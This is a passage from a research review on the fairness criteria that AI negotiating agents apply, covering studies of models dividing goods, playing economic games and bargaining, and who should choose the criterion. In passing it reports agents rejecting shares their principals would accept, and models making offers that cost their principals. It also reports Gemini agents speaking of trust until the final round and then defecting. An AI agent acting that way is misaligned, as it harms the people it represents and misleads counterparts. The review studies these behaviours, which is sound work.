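| Payoffs | Total | Smallest payoff | Nash product | Which rule selects it |
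|---|---|---|---|---|
| (35, 35) | 70 | 35 | 1,225 | Smallest gap |
| (45, 40) | 85 | 40 | 1,800 | None (it is envy-free) |
| (45, 65) | 110 | 45 | 2,925 | Maximin, leximin |
| (80, 40) | 120 | 40 | 3,200 | Sum, Nash product |
| (65, 25) | 90 | 25 | 1,625 | None |

GPT-4o and Claude mostly chose (35, 35), although three of the other options are better for both people. None of the criteria in this report would select that option. Gemini usually chose (80, 40), which both the sum and the Nash product select, so its choice doesn't distinguish between those two criteria.

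The main reason a model picks equal divisions from a list but doesn't propose them seems to be that it can't find them. When the researchers told the models to equalise payoffs, GPT-4o succeeded in between 3% and 37% of its answers, depending on the problem, and no other model got above 12%. Yet when told to maximise the total in the new problem, all four succeeded at least 88% of the time. Maximising the total is easier because one can give each item to whoever values it most, while equalising payoffs requires comparing whole divisions. The models' explanations describe handing out the items one by one to people who value them highly, which often produces a high total or an envy-free division but seldom an equal one.

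A model's proposals are therefore poor evidence of which outcome it would endorse. A designer could have a separate program list the possible divisions and let the model choose, but the choice of (35, 35) shows that they should first remove any option that is worse for everyone than another option.

### Are language models utilitarian?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, concluded that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as managers who assign questions to twelve smaller language models over about a hundred rounds. Each assignment counts as a benefit to the recipient, like a job offer. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of assignments, so equal numbers score 1. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to their cost. The researchers also tried some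 simple rules:

| Who assigns the questions | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 language models | 0.415 to 0.637 | 34.9 to 69.5 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| One of the recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 |

The models were not egalitarian, since random assignment was fairer than any of them. But they weren't good at maximising efficiency either. The simple efficiency rule scored 122, and no model reached 70. If the models had been sacrificing fairness for efficiency, they should have scored higher.

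A better explanation is that many models misjudged the recipients. Each manager saw the recipients' public ratings at the start. Shi and colleagues found that models ranked highly for general conversation tended to rely on these ratings even when actual results favored other recipients. A manager that keeps giving work to a highly rated recipient with mediocre results is following neither a utilitarian nor an egalitarian criterion.

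The label also has a conceptual problem. The efficiency score measures the benefit to whoever wants the questions answered, who isn't one of the recipients whose shares the fairness score compares. If each assignment is a benefit of the same size, the recipients' total payoff is the number of assignments, and a wasteful manager increases it because each failed question goes to another recipient.

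The benchmark's overall score multiplies fairness by efficiency to reward balance between them. Yet the rule that considered only efficiency scored 31.2 and the fairness rule scored 36.5, both higher than the best model, DeepSeek-V3, at 30.1. The ranking of models therefore doesn't show which of them balance the two well.

The models' behaviour was also easy to change. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Prompts with promised rewards for equal distributions or threatened penalties for unequal ones raised fairness by 0.08 on average but somewhat reduced efficiency.

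*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) uses "utilitarian" in yet another sense, for the view that one may harm somebody for the greater good. It presented six models with dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five, and all six found such acts more acceptable after a group discussion than when answering alone. A model could accept such harm and still divide money equally, or reject it and always maximise the total.

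### Judging one's own share

An agent that represents a principal will often have to judge whether its own side's share is good enough. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with 150 people on this kind of question. Each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to you, you get a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to you, and you are asked whether your share is acceptable. A quarter of the total is $59, so your share is *proportional*, meaning that it is worth at least the total divided by the number of people. You can't tell whether it is envy-free, because you don't know how the others split the rest.

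The researchers paired each person with a simulated participant that saw the same ten questions in the same order. The models gave the same answer as the paired person between 55% and 67% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for a coin toss. No model could match everyone, because people who saw the same question often disagreed. Larger models did no better. The best match was Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, reached 61%.

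Most of the models had stricter standards than people. When participants could see only their own items, people accepted 80% of the shares that were proportional or somewhat below proportional, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and Gemma 3 accepted 4%. One version of DeepSeek came close to people, with 77%. When participants could see every share, most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and other divisions less often.

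In some questions, participants could swap shares with another pirate. When a swap would benefit both sides, the models took it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. But many people also made swaps that helped the other pirate and left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

An envy-free division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist, so an agent that insists on one in a negotiation may reject an offer that its principal would gladly have accepted, and leave the principal with the fallback. Han and colleagues tried to correct the models by training two of them on the human answers, but the training mostly taught them to give the most common answer, which is a poor substitute for asking the principal, especially when people disagree.

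### Equal distribution in medicine

A medical study seems to contradict the view that language models are utilitarian. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 cases in which two defensible decisions served different ethical values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or allocating resources justly. When justice was one of the two values, the models chose it in 57% to 70% of cases, more often than any other value. Most of these choices fell under "equality", which the researchers describe as equal distribution of resources.

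Equality in this study concerns whether a therapy costing, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it consumes a disproportionate share of a limited budget, which is different from equal payoffs. Refusing to pay is often the utilitarian answer, as in Harsanyi's example of the expensive treatment for one severely disabled person, while leximin might well require paying. So the result is compatible with a utilitarian tendency and doesn't show that the models favour the worst-off.

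The choices varied strongly with who was making the decision. Among the GPT models, the odds of siding with the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as deference to authority, but the individuals and committees were deciding different cases, so other features of the cases could explain the difference. The same comparison is hardly possible for justice, because 324 of the 357 GPT responses to cases involving justice concerned committees and only 6 concerned individuals.

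### How the question determines the criterion

Some of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in what they counted. The rest seems to depend more on the question asked than on any stable view in the model. The clearest evidence is an analysis by Han and colleagues of the written reasoning of three models. When the models saw only their own share, 75% to 100% of their answers compared it with a quarter of the total. When they saw everyone's shares and had to decide whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When they had to say whether the share was acceptable and also knew how the others valued things, they mostly checked for envy. Changing the story from pirates to siblings or refugees made little systematic difference.

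In the study by Hosseini and Khanna, changing the request had a similar effect. All four models usually maximised the total when the prompt asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or just for an allocation, instead of the fairest one. The models' proposals also depended on whether they were outsiders or recipients, but not in a consistent direction. In one problem, Claude most often proposed payoffs of (48, 60, 52) as an outsider. As the second recipient, it proposed (49, 40, 54), which lowered its own payoff from 60 to 40. In the same problem, Gemini raised the third recipient's payoff from 52 to 97 when it took that role itself. People's answers didn't change significantly when they became one of the recipients.

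Even irrelevant details can change which division a model proposes. When Gemini had to answer in a fixed format, it proposed the same division in 99 of 100 answers to one problem, but in only 7 after the researchers listed the items in a different order. So if a designer lets the model choose the criterion, the way the prompt is written can affect the choice. Naming the criterion in the instructions helps only if the model can apply it, which the 2024 models could do for the sum but not for equality.

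### What a better test would look like

None of these studies shows that people or models follow the Nash product or leximin. In the main scenarios used by Moore and colleagues, the two criteria rank all ten combinations of payoffs in the same order, so those scenarios can't distinguish them. The researchers do report that people favoured the product over a rule based only on the smallest payoff. But in the main scenarios, the product and that rule differ only when the smallest payoffs are tied, and leximin would break those ties in the product's favour. Only the scenarios with randomly drawn payoffs can produce a real conflict between the product and leximin. They provide some evidence against leximin, but they don't rule out a sum with a penalty for inequality.

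A short menu could separate the main candidates. Suppose two people get nothing if they don't agree, and the options are these:

| Option | Payoffs | Total | Nash product | Smallest payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 3) | 23 | 60 | 3 | 17 |
| B | (14, 6) | 20 | 84 | 6 | 8 |
| C | (7, 9) | 16 | 63 | 7 | 2 |
| D | (6, 6) | 12 | 36 | 6 | 0 |

The sum selects A, the Nash product B and leximin C, while only someone who cares about equality above everything else would choose D. One question isn't enough to tell which criterion people use, because someone who subtracts half the gap between the payoffs from their total would also choose B. If the second person's payoffs were all multiplied by ten, someone using that rule would switch to C, while the Nash product would still select B. None of these studies tests for this scale invariance. People's choices might well change with scale,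 since most would think it matters whether a patient saves $6 or $60.

A model's answers to such questions might not predict what it does when others can respond. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found that preferences measured with standard questions did not consistently predict how models behaved in three social dilemmas.

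## How language models behave when they are players

Researchers have run many experiments in which language models play games and negotiate. The results show fairly well how often models cooperate, but much less about which welfare criterion, if any, the models follow, because most of the games have an outcome that is best by every criterion.

*GT-HarmBench* used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario has the structure of one of six symmetric two-player games. Fifteen models played both sides of each scenario, with no communication between the sides. On average, they reached the outcome with the largest total payoff in 61% of cases. Qwen3 30B reached it in 33%, Grok 4.1 Fast in 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 87%.

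| Game | Scenarios | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

In a Stag Hunt, both players do best if they take a risky action together, but a player who takes it alone does worse than by playing safe. Battle of the Sexes is the older name for Bach or Stravinsky. The models coordinated slightly less often than two players choosing at random, who would choose the same concert half the time.

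The sum, the smallest payoff and the Nash product select the same outcomes in 90% of the scenarios, and the exceptions are all games of Chicken. In those games, the difference is often only that the sum ranks "both swerve" level with "one swerves", while the other two criteria rank "both swerve" first. In the symmetric Battle of the Sexes, either meeting place satisfies every criterion. So Claude Opus 4.5, which cooperates in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas, could be following any of the three criteria.

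### Cooperation depends on how the game is presented

A model that followed a welfare criterion should make the same choice whether it reads the payoffs as a story or as numbers, but many models don't. When *GT-HarmBench* added explicit payoffs to its stories, the share of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and several others, and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Missing information about harms to third parties can't explain this more selfish play, because the stories still described harms that the payoffs leave out, such as those from autonomous weapons. When the models saw only the payoffs, they chose the Nash equilibrium in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

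Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, usually over several rounds, and collected 826,990 decisions. The models played each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Some models that look cooperative in one of these two studies look selfish in the other:

| Model | Both sides cooperate, one-shot stories (*GT-HarmBench*) | Model cooperates, repeated games (Affonso) |
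|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 69–71.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 56.2% |

The small GPT-5 models seem to cooperate because of the stories, and the Gemini 3 models because there are more rounds to come. Affonso's round-by-round results support the explanation for Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 but never in round 10, the last round. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not be reasoning backwards from the end of the game.

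This behavior can change quickly between versions, so a developer can't assume a new model will treat other parties as its predecessor did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

How often a model cooperates in other games also doesn't predict how hard it bargains. In a Nash demand game, each side names the share it wants and gets it if the two demands total no more than 100%. When different models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, and Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41%. These low demands look more like caution than fairness, because two players who each demand 41% leave 18% of the prize unclaimed, which no criterion would recommend.

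### What mediators and contracts change

*GT-HarmBench* also tested five interventions on six models by describing each arrangement in the prompt. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised the share of socially best outcomes from 62% to 93%. Binding contracts raised it only to 65%. In Chicken, models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight, and crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

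A mediator is therefore a promising way to get models to cooperate, at least in games like these, where the welfare criteria mostly agree on what the mediator should recommend.

### Taking turns

Models that play Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly can take turns getting the outcome each prefers. In 2023 experiments reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10). One partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so the two players chose the same option in only half the rounds.

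This gave GPT-4 an average of 5 points per round and its partner 3.5. If GPT-4 had followed the pattern, both would have averaged 8.5, so neither selfishness nor any welfare criterion can explain the failure. GPT-4 could also detect the pattern, since it correctly predicted its partner's moves from round 5 onwards when asked. It coordinated better when it had to predict its partner's move before each choice. This also helped with human partners, who numbered 195 according to *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026).

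Some later models coordinate better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick exchange messages before each round. GPT-4o coordinated less well with messages than without them. The effect of messages on the models' rewards varied between English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and the estimates are imprecise because the researchers ran each set-up only ten times.

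A coordination score doesn't show whether a pair of players takes turns. A pair that always chooses one player's favourite outcome gets the same score and total payoff as a pair that alternates, but only alternating gives both players equal payoffs. So it is still unclear whether newer models have learned to take turns.

### Dividing things without talking

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, studied a game in which two players divide discs without communicating. The players sit at different positions on a 9 × 9 board with several discs on it, and each privately assigns every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. The researchers paired the choices of two open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, with choices that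 students had made in an earlier experiment.

| Model and prompt | Model's average payoff | Human partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, ordinary prompt | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| 120B, ordinary prompt | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| 120B, told to be greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| 120B, told to cooperate | 29.1 | 32.9 |

The larger model earned no more for itself than the smaller one, but its partner did much better. Telling it to be greedy made little difference, and giving the models more time to reason didn't improve the payoffs.

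Of the simple strategies compared, the models' play most resembled giving each disc to the nearest player. This convention for avoiding conflict doesn't match any of the welfare criteria. If there are four discs of equal value and three are nearest to player 1, the convention divides them three to one, while equal gains and the Nash product require two each. The sum allows any division the players agree on, because a disc is worth the same to both. The convention resembles the local norms that some critics of a single criterion recommend, and it works here because people and models notice the same feature of the board.

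### When one side has more at stake

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, varied how alike the players were. In one of their games, two agents based on Gemini Pro repeatedly chose quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, and agent $i$ got

$$x_i(b_i - x_1 - x_2),$$

where $b_i$ is the agent's valuation. This is the Cournot game, a standard model of sellers who compete by choosing how much to produce. With valuations of 15 on both sides, the agents started at the selfish equilibrium of 5 units each and had cut back to 3.75 each by round 5. That raised each payoff from 25 to about 28.1, the best equal result available, and also gave the largest total.

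The agents often referred to fairness in their written reasoning, but the researchers had encouraged this in the cooperative prompts by explaining that mutual restraint is beneficial and advising the agents to signal restraint and punish exploitation. The agents also became more selfish as the last round approached.

When the valuations differed slightly, the agents still behaved as if they were alike. When the gap was large, they played selfish best responses. The change was sudden, though Yao and colleagues don't give the size of the gap at which it happened. An example with valuations of 15 and 12 suggests why equal treatment breaks down:

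| Arrangement | Quantities | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quantities | 3.375 each | (27.8, 17.7) | 45.6 |
| Selfish best responses | 6 and 3 | (36, 9) | 45 |
| Largest sum | 7.5 and 0 | (56.3, 0) | 56.3 |
| Equal gains over selfish play | Take turns producing alone | (38.4, 11.4) | 49.8 |

Agent 1 does worse with equal quantities than with selfish play, so it has good reason to abandon them. But the agents could take turns instead. If agent 1 produces 7.5 units alone in 68% of rounds and agent 2 produces 6 alone in the others, each gains 2.4 over selfish play. The Gemini agents seem to have had only one fair arrangement, equal quantities, and no replacement when it stopped working. An agent with a welfare criterion would have looked for another agreement.

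### Negotiating over several terms

Negotiations over price alone can't show whether an agent tries to increase the total gain, because the price only moves money between the two sides. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, therefore built AgenticPay, a set of 160 buying and selling tasks in which contracts also cover terms such as delivery times, return policies and lease length. These terms can matter more to one side than the other, so a good choice of terms increases the joint gain. Maximizing the sum of the gains determines these terms but leaves the price open. Equalizing the gains or maximizing the Nash product leads to the same terms but also requires a price that gives each side half the joint gain.

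The tasks range from one buyer and one seller to markets with several of each. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played all the roles. They nearly always reached a deal, and between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time. But the average deal secured only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the model. For every model, at most 8.9% of deals were both close to the maximum and reasonably even. The test for evenness was lenient, since a deal that secured the whole gain could pass with a 72 to 28 split.

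Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the largest joint gain in 21.2% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Claude's efficient deals were more often lopsided, so the two models had similar shares of deals that were both efficient and even (8.5% and 8.1%). These results are weak evidence that Claude leans towards maximising the sum and GPT-5.4 towards equality. Each agent knew only its own side's preferences and had instructions to keep them secret, so it couldn't work out which deal any criterion would select and could have missed the outcome it wanted.

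The benchmark's main score also favors some criteria over others. Its largest component is a Nash product, which gives 1 point to an even split of the full gain and 0.36 to a 90:10 split, although both splits have the same sum.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 216 people in a trading game. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and only green chips had a value that everyone knew. People played with other people, and each model played with copies of itself. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. A program written for the game achieved 74% to 80% across all versions.

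People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered more, sometimes five for one. Some of the models' proposals would have left them worse off, and other copies of the model readily accepted their offers.

Swapping equal numbers of chips doesn't necessarily give both players equal gains, even though it looks fair. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to its owner and $0.90 to another player, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. A one-for-one swap then gives them gains of $0.30 and $0.40. People may have judged fairness by the number of chips because they couldn't see each other's valuations. The models' generosity is harder to interpret as fairness, and it could cost their principals money if the other side bargained hard. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

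In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated a test in which six parties negotiate over five issues, such as the height of a building. They scored the proposals by the sum of the payoffs, the smallest payoff and the Nash product. The three scores mostly rose and fell together. This shows that the models weren't helping most parties at the expense of one, but it doesn't show which criterion guided them.

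### Words and deeds

None of the studies above had a model judge a division and then bargain over the same one, so they don't show whether a model that judges a division fair also bargains for it. Abels and colleagues found that stated preferences don't consistently predict play, which is a reason to doubt it. GPT-4o's behaviour is another reason, since it often picks an equal division from a list but proposed trades that favoured the other side in the chip game. However, those two tasks are too different for the comparison to prove much.

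The reasoning a model writes just before a move is more informative. *GT-HarmBench* classified 12,255 pieces of reasoning from four models. Appeals to the total benefit were 21 percentage points more common when the outcome was socially best than when it wasn't, and appeals to the worst-off were 13 points more common. Talk of maximising one's own payoff was 27 points less common. But in these games, the move that is best for the total is nearly always also best for the worst-off, so we can't tell from the moves which concern made the difference.

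A model's language can also change with its incentives. In Affonso's repeated games, the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then about strategy and defection in round 10. Someone who read only the earlier rounds could easily have taken them for fair-minded partners.

### An experiment that would separate the criteria

The asymmetric concert game with a shared coin would make a better test. Two agents would negotiate over the probability of going to Bach, and the researchers would change one feature of the game at a time. The criteria predict these probabilities:

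| Version of the game | Sum | Equal gains | Leximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, fallback of (0, 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Agent 2's payoffs multiplied by 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Fallback of (1, 0) | 100% | 33% | 0% | 75% |

No two criteria give the same answers in all three versions. Each model should also play both roles, because a selfish model would favor Bach as agent 1 and Stravinsky as agent 2, while a model applying an impartial criterion would propose the same probability in either role.

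The researchers would need to multiply the payoffs of agent 2's principal in two ways. One version would give the principal five times as many points, each worth a fifth as much money, and the other would make the principal's real stakes five times as large. A model that maximizes the sum of what the principals actually receive should respond only to the change in stakes, and one that maximizes the Nash product should respond to neither change.

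Comparing single-round games with repeated ones would show how much a model's fairness depends on whether it expects to play again. In repeated games, the agents could alternate instead of tossing a coin, but they should still choose Bach as often on average if they are following a criterion. They shouldn't be told which round is the last, since some models cooperate only until then. Both agents should be told all the payoffs, and a separate test should check that they can calculate what each criterion selects. Otherwise, a model that tries to equalise gains but miscalculates could be mistaken for one that isn't trying to.

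Nobody appears to have run this full experiment with language models. Stastny and colleagues used asymmetric payoffs, but their agents were simple learners. *GT-HarmBench* contains only symmetric games. Akata and colleagues gradually changed the payoffs until GPT-4 preferred the other option, at which point it switched to choosing that option every time. Yao and colleagues made the players unequal, but didn't vary the fallback or test whether rescaling the payoffs changed the agents' choices.

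## Who should choose the criterion

Better experiments could show which criterion a model follows, but not who was entitled to choose it. Political philosophers separate the *justification* of a rule (the reasons for thinking it good) from its *legitimacy* (whether whoever imposed it was entitled to). A rule can have one without the other, since a company could impose a good rule without the authority to do so, and a fair vote could adopt a bad one.

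The concertgoers are poor judges of which criterion to use because each has a stake in the answer. The first gets 4 under the sum, 3 under the Nash product and 2 under equal gains. The second gets 1, 1.5 and 2, so ranks the criteria in the opposite order.

If a principal who uses agents often is the enthusiast in a share $q$ of games, their average payoff is $1+3q$ under the sum, $1.5+1.5q$ under the Nash product and 2 under equal gains. All three are equal at $q=1/3$. Anyone who expects to be the enthusiast more often than that does best under the sum, and anyone who expects it less often does best under equal gains. The Nash product is never strictly best for anyone, so its support has to come from people who want a compromise or think it is right.

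### Developers

Developers already choose a criterion, whether or not they mean to, because training affects how their agents divide gains. There is a practical case for leaving the choice with them. They can give millions of agents the same default, which prevents clashes between criteria, and they can test whether a model can apply it. A developer with customers on both sides of an interaction also has less reason than either principal to favour one of them.

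The developer may still have a reason to favour one criterion. If it charges 10% of the total payoff, it earns 0.5 from Bach and 0.4 from Stravinsky, so it benefits when agents maximise the sum of payoffs. If it charges a subscription instead, and the second principal would cancel if the agents chose Bach too often, it benefits from a criterion that distributes payoffs more evenly.

The main objection is about power. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Claude's constitution isn't really a constitution, because Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that the 2023 version borrowed principles from sources as different as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

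The public seems to share the worry. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic (2026) ran through the polling company YouGov, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%.

### Principals

Principals have to live with the results, and each can instruct their own agent. If both concertgoers knowingly accept the fair coin flip, nobody else seems to have standing to object, at least if the evening affects only the two of them.

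However, one principal's choice also affects the other. If the first insists on the sum and the second on equal gains, both get 0. They could agree on a criterion before they know who will be the enthusiast, and Myerson's timing effect suggests that they would then choose the sum. But landlords and tenants rarely swap roles, so a landlord with a thousand flats would already know which criterion favours landlords when agreeing on one.

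If principals are left to choose the criterion, the developer may still make the choice in practice. Most people would probably never open a settings page that asked for a value of α, so their agents would use the developer's default.

### The people affected

Some people who have no agent are still affected by a criterion they did not choose. A person selling a bike may be answering messages from a buyer's agent, and the buyers in the collusion example lose from an agreement between two sellers' agents.

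In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that the usual goals for AI systems, such as following the user's intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties. They argue that these goals also leave out the need to justify what the system does to everyone it affects, including people with different values. They propose that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process.

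The argument builds on Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what is valuable, and evidence and argument alone won't bring them to agree.
2. Anyone who builds a single moral doctrine into a powerful technology therefore imposes it on people who reject it. This is true even if the doctrine is correct, because its supporters can't prove that to everyone else.
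3. Designers should therefore look for a fair way to choose principles that people with different values could accept.

Gabriel considers three ways of doing this. One is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people in Rawls's original position would choose behind the *veil of ignorance*, which hides their beliefs as well as their place in society. The third is to combine people's views through social choice methods, or voting and public discussion. Human rights can rule out extortion or discrimination, but they don't help with the concert game, because neither concert violates anyone's rights.

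Utilitarians and egalitarians could each object that a fair process has no value if it produces the wrong answer, but they still have to share a marketplace. A harder objection is that people disagree about what "fair" means. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that randomness has a role. If the strength of a claim is what the principal loses by going to the other concert, the first principal's claim is 2 and the second's is 1. A lottery weighted by these claims chooses Bach two thirds of the time, while one that treats the claims as equal chooses it half the time. So a fair process already requires comparing payoffs, which is part of what advocates of the different criteria disagree about.

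The scale at which a model is used also matters. Rawls's difference principle doesn't apply to single deals, but in a later essay Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms do apply to AI systems that help run a society's basic institutions. Those norms might apply to a model that bargained over a large share of a country's rents or wages, even though they wouldn't apply to any single negotiation.

### Choosing behind a veil

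*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of the veil with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of different density, and earned a bonus for every tree. The other three members were bots, though participants were told this in only one study. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help members in the denser fields, to harvest as many trees as possible, or help the most disadvantaged members. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, and others chose afterwards.

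| Study | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's field |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2. Larger sample | 2.6 times |
| 3. Real-time game | 2.2 times |
| 4. Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

The first estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, but the direction was the same in the first four studies. Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. Harsanyi's impartial observer would have chosen to collect as many trees as possible, because that gives the higher average harvest.

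Participants then got a new field at random and chose again, this time knowing their position. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and no longer benefited from it, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their choice. A rule that people still accept when it disadvantages them is easier to defend to the losers, which helps its legitimacy.

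Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to thoughts about fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison probably overstates the role of fairness, because people gave their reasons after choosing, and "it was fair" is a natural way to explain a decision to help the worst-off.

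The experiment also offered only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues suggest adding mixtures, such as maximising the average while guaranteeing a floor, which most of Frohlich and colleagues' groups chose. The result supports prioritising the worst-off over maximising the total, but it doesn't show that people would choose maximin from a longer list. The null result in the fifth study suggests that wording matters too. Whoever selects and words the principles therefore has some control over what people choose behind the veil. Participants in at least the first three studies all lived in the United Kingdom.

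### Training a rule to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people vote on rules after playing under them. In each round of their game, four players received coins and decided how many to invest in a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined each player's share. One player always received 10 coins per round, while the other three each received between 2 and 10, depending on the version of the game.

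The researchers compared three standard rules. *Strict egalitarian* divides the fund equally, *libertarian* pays players in proportion to the coins they invested, and *liberal egalitarian* pays in proportion to the share of their own coins that they invested. Suppose the wealthy player invests 5 of 10 coins and the others invest both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and the players end the round with these amounts, including any coins they kept:

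| Rule | Wealthy player | Each other player | Wealthy player if they had invested nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 9.4 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 13 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 7.5 | 5.0 | 10 |

Only the libertarian rule makes the wealthy player's investment worthwhile. None of the three rules gives every player the same gain, which would be 1.65 coins each for the round.

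Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the votes of these simulated players, and tested it on new groups of people. Each group played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Rival to the trained rule | Vote for the trained rule | Votes |
|---|---|---|
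| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 1,744 |
| Rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57.2% | 736 |
| People trained to divide the fund | 63.3% | 244 |

The winning rule resembles liberal egalitarianism, but it returns almost nothing to players who invest less than about half their coins. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it got 47.4% of the vote against liberal egalitarianism, so it had no clear advantage there.

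Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule trained to win votes could sacrifice a minority to a majority. In their game, the wealthy player was a minority of one. When the starting amounts were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players. The wealthy player soon stopped investing, and everyone ended up worse off. Being able to withhold investment gave the wealthy player some protection, which a minority with nothing to withhold would lack.

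A vote among users of AI agents could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 60% of users are the enthusiast in 30% of their concert games, and the other 40% are the enthusiast in 80% of theirs. Users in the majority average 1.9 per game under the sum and 2 under equal gains, so they vote for equal gains. This raises their average by 0.1 and lowers the minority's from 3.4 to 2.

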